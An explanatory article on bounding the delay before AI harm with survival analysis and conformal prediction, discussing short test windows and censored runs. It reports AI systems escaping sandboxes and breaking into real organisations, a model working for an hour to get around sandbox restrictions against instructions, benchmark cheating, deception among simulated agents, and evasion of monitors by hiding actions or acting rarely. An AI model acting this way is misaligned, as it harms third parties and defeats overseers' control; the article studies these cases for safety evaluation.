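# Short AI safety tests and delayed harm: why distribution-free bounds stop at the longest follow-up

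## What is a bound on the time to harm, and where does a test's length enter?

In an AI safety test, evaluators watch an AI system work, usually in a sandbox (a computer environment sealed off from real systems), and record whether it does harm. Such tests last minutes, hours or days, but people may then use the system for months, and some harms take weeks to appear. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, has methods for events that may happen after observation ends. Evaluators can use these methods to try to turn a test record into a bound on the time to harm, which is a length of time with a stated probability that harm comes after it, or before it.

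Suppose a developer runs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions) 1,000 times in a sandbox. The runs are independent, each lasts 72 hours, and nobody observes any harm. The developer must now decide whether to deploy the agent continuously for 30 days, or 720 hours. The runs total 72,000 hours, equal to 100 such deployments, but because each run stopped at 72 hours, the tests did not cover the last 90% of the planned deployment.

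An outside tester with a few days of access before release has the same problem, as would an automated evaluator that had to make its estimate before every action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail in which a second AI system estimates the probability that a candidate action will lead to harm, including long-term harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further. Its system compares the predicted risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it, and withholds the output if releasing it is too much riskier. The paper argues that the system is safe relative to what a reasoner could anticipate from the available data, which may differ from what actually happens. If those data contain no late consequences,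 an estimate of late harm has to rest on the system's prior assumptions or on analogy with other cases.

### The terms, on five runs

The time to harm, T, is the time from the start of a run, or from a single AI action, to the harm it causes. If no harm ever occurs, T is infinite. The follow-up is how long evaluators observe a run and its consequences. Here are five invented runs from a test with a planned follow-up of 72 hours per run.

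| Run | Follow-up ends at | Reason | What the evaluators know about T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | Harm occurs | Exactly 10 hours |
| B | 20 hours | The sandbox crashes | Later than 20 hours, perhaps infinite |
| C | 40 hours | Harm occurs | Exactly 40 hours |
| D | 72 hours | The test ends | Later than 72 hours, perhaps infinite |
| E | 72 hours | The test ends | Later than 72 hours, perhaps infinite |

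Runs B, D and E are censored, meaning that observation ended before the event, so the evaluators know only that T is later than that point. The longest follow-up, τ, is the longest that the test design allows a run to be observed. Here τ is 72 hours.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that no harm has occurred by time t. A simple count gives a poor estimate of it. If the evaluators treat run B as harmless, three runs in five survive the test, or 60%. If they exclude it, two in four survive, or 50%. Run B is good evidence about the first 20 hours and no evidence about the rest. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that this method counts each case for as long as it is under observation. At hour 10, one of the five runs under observation causes harm, so four-fifths survive. At hour 40, one of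 the three still under observation causes harm, so two-thirds survive. The estimate of S(t) is therefore 1 until hour 10, 0.8 until hour 40, and 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 from then until hour 72, where the curve stops. The estimate would be the same whether runs D and E caused harm in hour 73 or never did.

The hazard is the rate at which harm occurs at time t among runs still free of it. In the toy set its estimate is 1/5 at hour 10, 1/3 at hour 40 and zero elsewhere. With more data, analysts would smooth these spikes into a curve. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the total hazard from the start to time t. At hour 72 it is 1/5 + 1/3 = 0.53, which equals the survival estimate only by coincidence. Clark and colleagues suggest interpreting H(t) as the expected number of events per case if the event could repeat. The survival function S(t) can be calculated from H(t), and vice versa, because S(t) = exp(−H(t)).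 With five runs, this formula gives exp(−0.53) = 0.59 rather than the survival estimate of 0.53, and the gap shrinks as the number of runs under observation grows.

Whether these estimates are valid depends on why observation stopped. If the sandbox crashed because the agent in run B was doing something dangerous, B was at more risk than the runs that stayed in the count, and the estimate of S(t) is too high. Evaluators avoid this bias if they fix the stopping time in advance, as in the 1,000-run test, where every run is censored at 72 hours. In that test, the estimated survival function is 1 and the estimated hazard is zero up to τ, and there is no estimate of either beyond τ.

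Researchers have begun to record AI tests in this form, often with steps or attempts in place of hours. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses an agent's first episode-ending claim as the event, and treats agents that reach step 20 without making one as censored at that step. But Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 of them grouped runs that had used up their budget of attempts with runs that had failed, which hides the censoring.

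Bouke also calculates how a test's length affects its result. Suppose that at every attempt an agent is as likely to break out of its limits as to finish its task within them. With unlimited attempts, half of all runs end in a breakout and the other half never have one, whatever the chance per attempt. After ten attempts, breakouts have occurred in 9.2% of runs if each chance is 1%, and in 44.6% if each is 10%. A ten-attempt test would therefore make the 1% agent look almost five times as safe as the 10% agent, although both are equally likely to break out eventually.

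### Two bounds and the decisions they serve

A lower prediction bound is a time L that the time to harm, T, reaches or exceeds with at least a stated probability. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, write this as P(T ≥ L) ≥ 1 − α, where α is the tolerated chance of error, for example 0.1. A developer can use such a bound to decide how long to let a system run before somebody inspects or resets it. A low bound can mean that the risk is high or that there is little data on similar cases. Candès and colleagues, writing with patients in mind, regard either as a reason for attention.

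The closest AI counterpart comes from Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They measure time as T, the number of responses a language model generates to a given prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. They study when the first failure will come, whereas most earlier work studied how probable a failure is. The two questions are equivalent if the responses are independent. For example, if each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, then with 90% probability the first unsafe one comes no earlier than about the 105,000th. Ten trial responses would almost certainly all be safe. It still makes sense to ask when the first failure will come if the responses depend on one another, as they do when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Davidov and colleagues suggest using a lower bound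 on T to set usage limits, to identify prompts that need stronger checks, and to compare models.

An upper prediction bound is a time U by which the harm will have occurred with a stated probability. It helps people decide how long to watch an action before concluding that it will not cause harm. For actions that never cause harm, the time to harm T is infinite. If 99% of actions are harmless, there is no finite time by which 90% of all actions have caused harm, so the upper bound for a randomly chosen action is infinite even if the distribution is known perfectly. A useful bound covers only the actions that eventually cause harm. Suppose that 1% of actions do, and that 90% of their harms occur within U hours. An action that has caused no harm after U hours then has about a 0.1% chance of causing harm later, down from 1%. Without a value for U, nobody can say how much a period without harm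 should lower the estimated risk.

Two patients can have nearly equal lower bounds on survival time and upper bounds that are far apart. Holmes and Marandon (2024), in *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis*, plot such a pair, whose survival curves lie close together at first and separate later. A doctor who saw only the lower bounds would take the patients for similar cases.

Either bound could in principle settle the 30-day decision. A lower bound of at least 720 hours would be enough if it held with a probability high enough for the stakes. An upper bound of 72 hours or less on the harms that do come would also be enough if the developer had good grounds for it, because the 1,000 clean runs would then already have exposed most of what there was to find. But a test that stops at hour 72 doesn't observe the hazard between hours 72 and 720, which the developer needs to know for the lower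 bound, or how late harms arrive, which the developer needs to know for the upper bound.

### Coverage without a known distribution

The coverage of a bound is the probability that it holds for a new case. One way to get the desired coverage is to assume a formula for the distribution of T, fit it to the data, and calculate the bound from it, but the coverage is then only as accurate as the formula. A distribution-free method keeps its coverage whatever the distribution of T, provided that the cases come independently from one population. The method still relies on this assumption, which fails if the tasks in the sandbox differ from those in deployment.

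Conformal prediction is the best-known family of such methods. It uses held-out cases to correct any model's predictions until they reach a chosen coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with the split version. The analyst fits a model on one part of the data, measures its errors on the other part (the calibration set), sorts those errors, and uses one of them as the margin for new predictions.

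A case without censoring shows why this works. Suppose a model predicts the time to harm from a description of the task, and evaluators have watched 19 calibration runs until the harm occurred. For each run, they divide the actual time by the predicted time, then sort the 19 ratios. Suppose the second smallest ratio is 0.4 and the eighteenth smallest is 2.5. The ratio for a new run from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of falling below the second smallest calibration ratio, which happens if it takes first or second place. If the model predicts 50 hours for the new run, then T is at least 0.4 × 50 = 20 hours with 90% probability. By the same reasoning, T is at most 2.5 × 50 = 125 hours with 90% probability. Both bounds hold together with 80% probability. The general rule for n calibration values is to take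 the value of rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the bottom for the upper bound and from the top for the lower one. In this example, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18.

A poor model produces widely scattered ratios and hence loose bounds, but the coverage stays at 90%. This coverage depends on the twenty runs being equally likely to appear in any order, a property called exchangeability, which holds for independent draws from one population.

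Coverage is an average over new cases and over the calibration data, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. If one task in ten were risky, a bound could hold for 95% of routine tasks and only 45% of risky ones and still have 90% coverage. The bound also needs enough calibration values. With eight calibration runs and a 90% target, the rule requires a ninth value, which doesn't exist, so the only valid bound is the trivial one that admits every possible time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats this case separately in its proof. A nontrivial bound needs at least nine values for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

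A tester can fix that shortage by adding more runs of the same length. The 1,000-run test has a different shortage, because it contains no observed value of T and shows only that T exceeded 72 hours in each run. Versions of conformal prediction for censored data can still produce lower bounds from such a record. But Holmes and Marandon observe that when observation always stops at the same fixed time, the only upper bound valid for every distribution is infinity.

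### When the clock starts and stops

Clark and colleagues advise researchers to state what the event is and when observation starts and ends. In an AI test, observation can start at the beginning of the run or at an individual action, and the choice changes the length of follow-up. An action that the agent takes in hour 70 of a 72-hour run has two hours of follow-up left. For a guardrail that judges single actions, the relevant time is from the action to the harm. The deployment decision concerns whole runs, so the 1,000-run example measures time from the start of each run.

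The time to harm ends when the harm occurs, even if nobody discovers it until much later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test runs in which Claude models, the company's AI systems, reached the open internet through a misconfiguration and broke into real organisations. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The harm therefore followed the action by about an hour at most. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. The two affected organisations it was able to reach had noticed nothing. A later assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed and Anthropic identified only in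 August. The runs in all four incidents had lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

An evaluator who finalized the record of such a run at hour 72 would have marked it as censored and free of harm, and the estimated survival function would have been too high. Bouke similarly points out that the estimated hazard is too low if an agent hides what it does from a monitor that only watches. The 1,000-run example avoids this problem by assuming that the evaluators notice every harm that occurs within the 72 hours. If discovery typically takes a day, that assumption is false for the last day of every run, and the test is a good guide only to the first 48 hours.

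## How long do AI safety tests run, and which harms come later?

The 72-hour runs in the example are long by current standards. In published accounts, single test runs last from minutes to about a day and a half, and outside testers have between a few days and four weeks before release to complete all their runs. The longest follow-up, τ, must be shorter than this access period because testers also need time to prepare the runs and check the results.

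### The time outside testers get

The main public guide to test length is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get much less. They judge that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer period can delay a release, and the developer may meanwhile change the model so much that the evaluators have tested a different version from the one people will use.

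*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long testers had access to models before release, based on testers' reports and system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models). An AI model did the research, and miclchen only spot-checked it. But the entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 matches the figure from Charnock and colleagues, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release.

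| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
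| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

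In three working days, testers can complete a run of about 72 hours, as in the example, if they start it at once. Even 20 business days, normally four weeks or 672 hours, are too short for a single run as long as the planned 720-hour deployment. Developers can start earlier. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and it generally tests several versions of a model during training. But a long run on an earlier version tests only that version, and follow-up of the final version can't start until training ends.

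### How long a single run lasts

METR's standard test of a new model is about as large as the example. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff launch six independent runs on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. All the runs would finish in about a day if nothing broke, so no single run can last much longer than a day. The process still takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up the model, restart failed runs and check for cheating.

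The best-known result of these runs is the time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. Task length here is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a ten-hour task in two or three hours.

METR (2026) estimated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. All three come from the same set of runs, so the 270-hour estimate does not mean that anyone observed the model for 270 hours.

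The UK AI Security Institute limits its cyber tests by tokens. In April 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at taking over a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The model succeeded three times, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The institute estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours for the attack. The model's performance was still improving at the token limit, so some of the seven failures may be censored runs that would have succeeded with a higher limit. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

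Other published figures measure the breadth of testing or the effort behind it. Anthropic ran its recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. Like the 72,000 hours in the example, these totals combine many separate pieces of work, so readers can't tell from them how long the longest one lasted.

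A few run lengths are public, such as the 10 to 34 hours for the runs in Anthropic's security incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions a 30-hour task from prerelease testing, in which the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Neither example comes from a test of delayed harm, and both are less than half as long as the runs in the example.

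### What OpenAI's evaluations missed

Limited use inside a company can last longer than a test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not captured, such as acting outside its sandbox, and OpenAI paused access. The company then built new evaluations from these failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole runs as well as single actions. After testing the changes, it restored limited access.

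In one of the failures, staff had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to an internal channel, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public code repository. OpenAI reports that the model took about an hour to get past the sandbox restrictions that blocked the submission.

A 72-hour run is long enough for a failure that takes an hour. OpenAI's evaluations probably missed this kind of behaviour because of what they tested rather than how long they ran. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met such a barrier, so people designing evaluations around those models had little reason to test for one that kept trying. A developer who only lengthened the same tests might miss the failure again.

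OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, but it did not report how often failures occurred or how far into a run they came. By July, it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. That record is also censored at its longest follow-up of several weeks.

More testing time would also leave some questions open. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved overtly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade monitoring. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

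### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Emergence World is a simulated town in which AI agents live together for days or weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four copies each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four. All the agents kept their memories throughout and had the same rules, which prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. An agent could die if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. In the table, crimes are punches, thefts and acts of arson.

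| World | Survivors out of ten | Crimes over time | Crimes as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily for all 15 days | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all died within four days) | Rose rapidly until the agents died | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0.4% |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 in all; rose quickly, then levelled off | From 0.04% (Claude agents) to 4.2% (Gemini agents) |

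Akkil and colleagues call the 15 days real time in one place and simulated time in another. Both descriptions are correct if the town ran at real-world speed, which is the most likely reading because its clock followed New York time and the agents received live weather and news.

The crime counts separated within the first week, and by then the general outcome of each world was essentially fixed, so early warning signs may predict later trouble. But a week is more than twice as long as the 72-hour runs in the example. A 72-hour test might have ended before the last Grok agent died, and it could not have shown whether the rise in the Gemini world would stay steady or soon level off.

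The sample is small. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found the same general pattern each time, though the numbers differed. However, their detailed results come from one representative run per world. The ten agents in a world influence one another, so they do not count as ten independent cases.

The result also depends on how harm is defined. The Claude world had no crimes, so it is censored at 15 days if harm means crime. But it had the most confirmed deception, including 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none left, so harm occurred within the follow-up if deception counts.

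### Five causes of delay

There is little evidence on how long AI harms take to arrive. OpenAI gave a clock time for one failure, and the Emergence World results cover five populations. Neither source is enough to estimate the distribution of T, the time to harm. We can still sort delays by cause, which determines whether many short runs can replace a long one.

An agent's memory and context (the text it takes into account at a given moment) grow as it works, and errors in them can accumulate. OpenAI's finding about forgotten instructions is the most direct evidence of this. After OpenAI trained the model to remember better, the model stayed aligned through longer runs. In Emergence World, small differences on the first day grew into qualitatively different behaviour by the second week. When harm comes from accumulation, the hazard depends on how long the run has already lasted. Another thousand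 runs that stop at hour 72 would therefore provide no data on the hazard in later hours. Researchers have used METR's data to estimate whether the hazard actually rises during a run.

A harm can also come late simply because it is rare. If the hazard is constant at one harm per 10,000 hours, a 30-day deployment has about a 7% chance of harm. The 1,000 runs of 72 hours would produce about seven harms on average, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand. When rarity is the only reason for the delay, many short runs can therefore replace a long one, if they contain the same kinds of situation as the deployment. A capable agent might also choose to act rarely. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 lists "intentionally taking actions very rarely" among the capabilities related to evading safeguards.

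Sometimes an agent's action causes harm only later. For example, an agent might write faulty code in hour 5 that does no harm until an attacker exploits it months later. Good figures on such delays are scarce. To measure them, researchers would have to trace each failure to a particular code change and establish that an AI system wrote it. Besides running longer tests, evaluators can inspect the code as soon as the agent has written it.

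The benchmark results that OpenAI's model published are a small real example of an early act with later consequences. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one produced by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. A harm that happens right away but is discovered late, as with the malicious software package in Anthropic's tests, is a separate problem.

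Other delays end when something happens outside the system. An agent that keeps a company's accounts may work well until its first month-end closing, and an agent that reads email may be safe until somebody sends it an attack. The agent's running time then matters less than the date or the attacker's plans. A thousand runs that all start on the first of the month would miss the closing, while runs with varied start dates would include it. The Emergence World platform can stage outside shocks such as phishing attacks, shortages and infrastructure failures, but the 15-day study varied only the models, so it provides no figures on such delays.

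Users may also change while the agent stays the same. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week randomised study of nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. A sandbox test without human users cannot detect such an effect however long it runs, and a four-week study cannot detect effects that take longer to appear.

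Other agents can have a similar influence. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in the world where all agents used Grok, but 0.4% in the mixed world. The Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed world, though three events in one run are weak evidence of a rise. If the surroundings change the hazard roughly tenfold, as in Grok's case, the deployed runs no longer come from the population that the evaluators sampled, and even a bound on the first 72 hours may fail.

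## What can be guaranteed within the tested period without assuming a distribution?

After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that a run causes harm within 72 hours is 0.30%. If that chance is p, the chance that 1,000 independent runs all stay free of harm is (1 − p)^1000. For p = 1% this is about 0.004%, so a clean test practically rules out a risk that high. For p = 0.1% it is 37%, so a clean test would be unsurprising. By convention, statisticians set the 95% limit at the value of p that gives a clean test a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.30%.

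If n runs are each followed for 72 hours and none causes harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of harm within 72 hours is about 3/n when n is large. Showing that the chance is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. The same limit applies to every shorter period, because a run that causes harm within 24 hours also causes harm within 72. The calculation uses only whether each run caused harm, so it doesn't assume anything about how the hazard changes over the 72 hours.

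Whether 0.30% is low enough depends on how many copies of the agent will run. If the true chance of harm were at this limit, 100 copies running for 72 hours would have a 26% chance of causing at least one harm, and 1,000 copies would have a 95% chance. So 1,000 test runs without harm do not rule out a 95% chance of at least one harm in the next 1,000 runs.

### The lower prediction bound from a clean test

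The same record gives a lower prediction bound. For each run, the evaluators know the smaller of T and 72 hours, which is 72 hours in all 1,000 cases. The conformal rule for a 90% bound takes the 901st largest value (0.9 × 1,001, rounded up). Since all the values are equal, the bound is 72 hours. It would also be 72 hours at 50% coverage.

Nine clean runs would also have given a 90% bound of 72 hours. The other 991 runs let the evaluators claim higher coverage for the same 72 hours. The highest coverage the rule can support with 1,000 runs is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, where the bound is the smallest of the 1,000 values. For any higher coverage, 1,000 runs are too few, and the bound falls to zero.

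The 99.9% is consistent with the 0.30% limit, which corresponds to 99.7% coverage, because the two are different kinds of guarantee. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2023) defines both. The 99.9% is an average over many imagined repetitions of the whole test, including those in which harm occurs and the bound comes out lower. The 99.7% is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which means the evaluators can be 95% confident that coverage is at least this high for the one test they ran. A developer has only one test record, so the second kind is usually more relevant to a release decision.

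### Runs that stop at different times

In many tests, the follow-up differs from run to run. Suppose evaluators run an agent on 400 coding tasks and 400 web tasks. Every coding run has a 72-hour limit. Web runs are expensive, so the evaluators randomly give one in four a 72-hour limit and the rest a 24-hour limit. The limit is the censoring time C, and the kind of task is the description X.

The simplest approach treats min(T, C), the time when observation of a run ends for either reason, as the time to harm. Because min(T, C) is never later than T, any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on T, and ordinary conformal prediction can supply one. But this bound can be far too low. In the example, 300 of the 800 runs end by hour 24 whatever the agent does, so a 90% bound on min(T, C) can't exceed 24 hours, even though the evaluators planned to watch the other 500 for 72 hours.

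Candès and colleagues calculate the loss when harm and censoring both occur at constant rates, with censoring b times as frequent as harm. The naive bound is then the true bound divided by 1 + b, so it approaches zero as b grows. For example, if harm takes an average of 1,000 hours and observation lasts an average of 100, b is 10. The true 90% bound is about 105 hours, and the naive bound is under 10 hours.

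Without more knowledge about the censoring, no method can do better. Suppose the description X is continuous, such as a numerical risk score, and a method produces a valid 90% lower bound on T for every distribution in which C is independent of T among cases with the same X. By Theorem 1 of Candès and colleagues, this bound must also be a 90% lower bound on min(T, C).

The proof compares two worlds. In the real world, C and T are independent given X. In an imagined world, every run that the evaluators stopped watching would have caused harm at that exact moment, so the time to harm is min(T, C). Both worlds produce the same records and therefore the same bounds. The imagined world violates the independence assumption, but Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that no statistical test can reliably detect such a violation when X is continuous. If a test raises an alarm at most 10% of the time in every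 world with independence, it also does so at most 10% of the time in any world without it. The event "harm comes before the bound" is a test of this kind, because it has at most a 10% chance in every world with independence. It therefore has at most a 10% chance in the imagined world, so the bound holds for min(T, C).

### Keeping the long runs and reweighting them

This result does not apply if evaluators know the censoring mechanism, which is the probability that a case with description X has a follow-up of at least a given length. In the example, they know it exactly because they drew the lots themselves.

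Candès and colleagues choose a cutoff c₀ and keep only the cases with C ≥ c₀. For these cases, min(T, c₀) is always known, because it is either the observed time of a harm that came before c₀ or c₀ itself. With a cutoff of 72 hours, the evaluators keep all 400 coding runs and the 100 web runs with the longer limit. This reduces the share of web tasks from half to a fifth. Weighting each case by 1/P(C ≥ c₀ | X), which is 1 for a coding run and 4 for a web run, restores the original mix.

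The weights can change the lower bound. Suppose the agent caused harm before hour 60 in 8 of the 400 coding runs and 20 of the 100 web runs. The unweighted share is 28/500, or 5.6%, so 60 hours would qualify as a 90% lower bound. With each web run weighted by 4, the share is (8 + 4 × 20)/800, or 11%, so the bound must be earlier than 60 hours.

The analyst then uses ordinary split conformal prediction, but measures the model's errors against min(T, c₀), applies the weights when choosing the safety margin, and caps the resulting bound at c₀. A higher cutoff allows higher bounds but leaves fewer cases to calculate them from.

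If the analyst has to estimate the censoring mechanism from data, the method is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data, coverage is approximately right if either the censoring model or the time-to-harm model is accurate. In simulations with a 90% coverage target, standard survival models mostly fell short, the naive bound met the target but was close to zero, and the cutoff method's coverage was close to 90%.

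Candès and colleagues also applied the method to 14,861 people in the UK Biobank health database who had tested positive for COVID-19, of whom 484 had died of it by the end of the study. They used a target coverage of 99% and a cutoff of 14 days. Because most survival times were censored, they could only calculate a range for the true coverage, but it was narrow and close to 99%. In a version with partly simulated data, the method typically gave patients in the lower half of predicted risk a bound of exactly 14 days. Many would have lived far longer, but the method had discarded all information about later times.

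A single cutoff works poorly if some kinds of case have much longer follow-up than others. Suppose coding runs last 72 hours and web runs never last more than 8. A cutoff of 72 hours excludes every web run, while a cutoff of 8 hours limits the bound for coding tasks to 8 hours. Gui and colleagues let the cutoff vary by case. Their method tests a series of candidate bounds, ordered from shorter to longer, that each assign a time to every case. For each candidate, it keeps the cases followed for at least their assigned time and calculates the weighted share in which harm occurred before that time. It then chooses the longest candidate for which this share, and the share for every shorter candidate, is at most 10%. In this example, bounds could reach 72 hours for coding tasks and 8 hours for web tasks.

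### When some censoring times are unknown

Both methods require the censoring time of every case, including those in which harm came first, a condition statisticians call Type I censoring. It holds if runs end only at planned limits, but not if the sandbox sometimes crashes. If an agent causes harm at hour 10 and the sandbox would have crashed at hour 20, the evaluators never learn about the crash, so they can't tell whether the run belongs among those with a follow-up of at least 72 hours. Keeping only the runs with known censoring times would drop every run in which harm came first.

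Candès and colleagues cautiously treat a crash as if it were harm. Their method then gives a lower bound on the time to harm or crash, whichever comes first, which is also a lower bound on the time to harm. The bound holds even if crashes are related to harm, as when a dangerous action brings down the sandbox. However, the planned limits must be independent of both harm and crashes, given the task description. Evaluators can ensure this by fixing the limits in advance. If crashes are common, the bound will be low.

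Other methods work without a complete set of censoring times by estimating what is missing. Sesia and Svetnik (2025) name three in *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*: an earlier one of their own, one by Farina and colleagues, and one from *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (2025), by Davidov, Feldman and three other researchers. All three still assume that the censoring time is independent of the time to harm among cases with the same description. Si and Qiu (2025), who propose another method in *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data*, write that Sesia and Svetnik's method fills in the unknown censoring times from a model of the censoring. The coverage of Sesia and Svetnik's method is approximately right if either that model or the model of the time to harm is accurate.

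Si and Qiu's own method estimates the coverage of each candidate bound directly and corrects the estimate for errors in the underlying models. Its guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. It also requires that every kind of case has some chance of a follow-up at least as long as the bound. Otherwise, Si and Qiu explain, the data contain too little information about harm up to that time. To meet this requirement, their software caps each bound at the time when the case's estimated chance of still being under observation falls to 0.1%.

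Crashes in which the agent played no part do not invalidate any of these methods if the evaluators can model when crashes happen. It is a bigger problem when an operator stops a run because it looks dangerous. The stopping time then depends on how close the run was to causing harm, which the task description does not capture, so the independence assumption fails.

### Testers who choose the censoring times

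Davidov and colleagues applied these methods to the number of responses up to the first unsafe one, which they call "time-to-unsafe-sampling". The tester decides when follow-up ends, whereas in a hospital that depends on patients and circumstances. The tester does this by setting the maximum number of responses to generate for each prompt, which is the censoring time C. The tester therefore knows the weights exactly and needs no model of the censoring.

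The tester must also divide a limited budget among the prompts. Each prompt's limit, C, may depend on the prompts but not on the responses. If the tester raised a prompt's limit after seeing a worrying response, C would depend on T and the guarantee would fail. Generation can still stop at the first unsafe response, because T is then known.

A simple plan is to draw every prompt's limit at random from the same geometric distribution (the distribution of the number of tries until a first success). Suppose the budget is 10 responses per prompt on average and the tester wants to check a bound of 100. A random limit with an average of 10 has about a 1 in 34,000 chance of reaching 100. Almost no prompts would contribute to the check, and any that did would have a weight of about 34,000, so one unsafe response could dominate the result.

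In Davidov and colleagues' plan, a model first estimates how many responses the check will require for each prompt. A random draw then decides whether the tester generates that many responses or none. In the example, the tester would test one prompt in ten, with up to 100 responses each. The expected number of responses is the same, but each tested prompt has a weight of only 10.

If prompts differ in how many responses they need, giving them equal chances wastes some of the budget. Davidov and colleagues choose the chances that make the average weight as small as the budget allows, because large weights make the estimated error rate less stable. Each prompt's best chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses it needs, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a prompt that needs 400 responses has half the chance of one that needs 100.

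### The coverage theorem and its weight limit

The plan requires a maximum number of responses per prompt, M. The model may estimate that a very safe prompt needs a million responses, but the method replaces any estimate above M with M. This guarantees that no weight exceeds γ = nM/B, or 1 if 1 is larger, where n is the number of calibration prompts and B is the total budget.

Davidov and colleagues' theorem gives a probably approximately correct guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the coverage of the bound is at least

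1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n).

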